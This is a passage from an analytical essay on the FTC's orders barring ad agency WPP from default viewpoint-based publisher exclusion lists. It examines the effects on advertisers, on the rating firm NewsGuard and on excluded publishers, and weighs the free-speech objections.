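The ban on viewpoint lists is very broad, however. It covers judgements that a story is "misinformation" or biased, and its definition leaves out only fraud, so there is no exception for extremist views. If a lawful neo-Nazi group ran an American website, the order, read literally, would stop WPP from excluding the site because of its ideology unless a client asked. WPP could probably exclude it for another reason, such as inciting violence, but there might be no such reason if the site stayed within the law.

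The ban on viewpoint lists is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's view that agencies should compete by offering different brand safety standards. It prohibits WPP from offering a strict misinformation list as its default, even if WPP writes the list alone and no other agency has one. The Commission could answer that, without the ban, agencies might continue the old agreement by quietly maintaining similar lists. FTC lawyers point out that four days after GARM dissolved, GroupM told business partners it would keep following GARM's standards. But the ban still removes one way for an agency to differ from its competitors.

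### From the agency's default to the client's choice

The exception for a client's express direction means advertisers can still avoid any publisher they like. The result changes only when the advertiser gives no instruction.

Suppose an agency has 100 clients. Ten want to avoid sites with a poor reliability rating, ten want to advertise on them, and 80 have never thought about it. If the agency excludes the sites by default, only the ten clients that want to advertise on them might fund them. If it may exclude them only when a client asks, that number rises to 90, even though no client has changed its opinion.

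Many of the 80 will probably give no instructions under the orders, because people rarely give instructions about a problem they don't know they have. Ahmad and colleagues found that many managers did not know their companies' ads had appeared on misinformation sites.

A client that wants to act has more work to do. It can direct WPP to use NewsGuard's ratings, and the two may discuss where to spend, but it cannot adopt a viewpoint-based list that WPP compiled for someone else. A large company can afford to write and maintain its own list, while a small one may not bother.

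Some clients may also hesitate to put such an instruction in writing, particularly if they have other business before the government. WPP's compliance reports must include how many times each publisher appears on exclusion lists that clients requested because of political ideology. The reports don't have to name the clients, but the Commission can inspect the underlying records.

Clients also benefit, because one that wants conservative readers no longer loses them to a default it never chose. It also gets a say in a decision about its own money that its agency might otherwise have made without telling it. In 2017 many advertisers learned from a newspaper what their agencies had been buying for them. An agency that excludes publishers without asking is safer for the client's reputation, but the client understands its own campaign no better than those advertisers did.

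### Rating firms and excluded publishers

The orders also affect NewsGuard, although it is not a defendant. It sells advertisers lists of untrustworthy sites, and what it measures closely matches the orders' wording about "journalistic standards" set by a third party. An agency can no longer apply NewsGuard's ratings across all its clients, so NewsGuard would have to persuade hundreds of advertisers individually instead of a handful of agencies.

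The best argument for NewsGuard rests on free speech, because a reliability rating is an opinion and the government has restricted who may act on it. *Oh Look, The MAGA FTC Built The Censorship Industrial Complex*, a commentary on the April orders, says the Commission claims to restore the marketplace of ideas "by directly removing a participant from it". The Cato Institute's *Judge Tosses Musk's Antitrust Suit Against Departing X Advertisers* calls it an open question how far the First Amendment limits government agencies that join campaigns against ideological ad boycotts.

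The Commission replies that a worthy aim does not excuse an agreement between competitors. It cites Supreme Court decisions against engineers who had agreed not to compete on price and dentists who had agreed on how to deal with patients' insurers. This reply is strong where agencies actually agreed, but weaker as a defence of the ban on lists that one agency adopts alone. WPP has promised to cooperate with the Commission in defending the order if an outsider challenges it in court.

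Excluded publishers have a separate complaint that does not depend on anyone's motives. When buyers decide separately, a publisher that one of them misjudges can still sell to the rest. Suppose each of six agencies has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a site. If they decide independently, the chance that all six reject it is 0.3⁶, or about 0.07%. If they all follow one decision, it is 30%. Real agencies would not be independent, since many use the same vendors, and GARM's floor was a definition rather than a list of sites. But the disagreements between vendors show that ratings could often go either way, and a publisher excluded by a shared rating has few large buyers left.

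Publishers have a right to object to a joint decision but no claim on any particular company's money, and the client exception preserves that distinction. Some publishers may regain ads they had lost because of an agency's default. WPP's first annual compliance report, due in April 2027, should show the Commission how often clients have chosen to exclude each publisher, though the order does not specifically require figures on how much advertising each has gained or lost.
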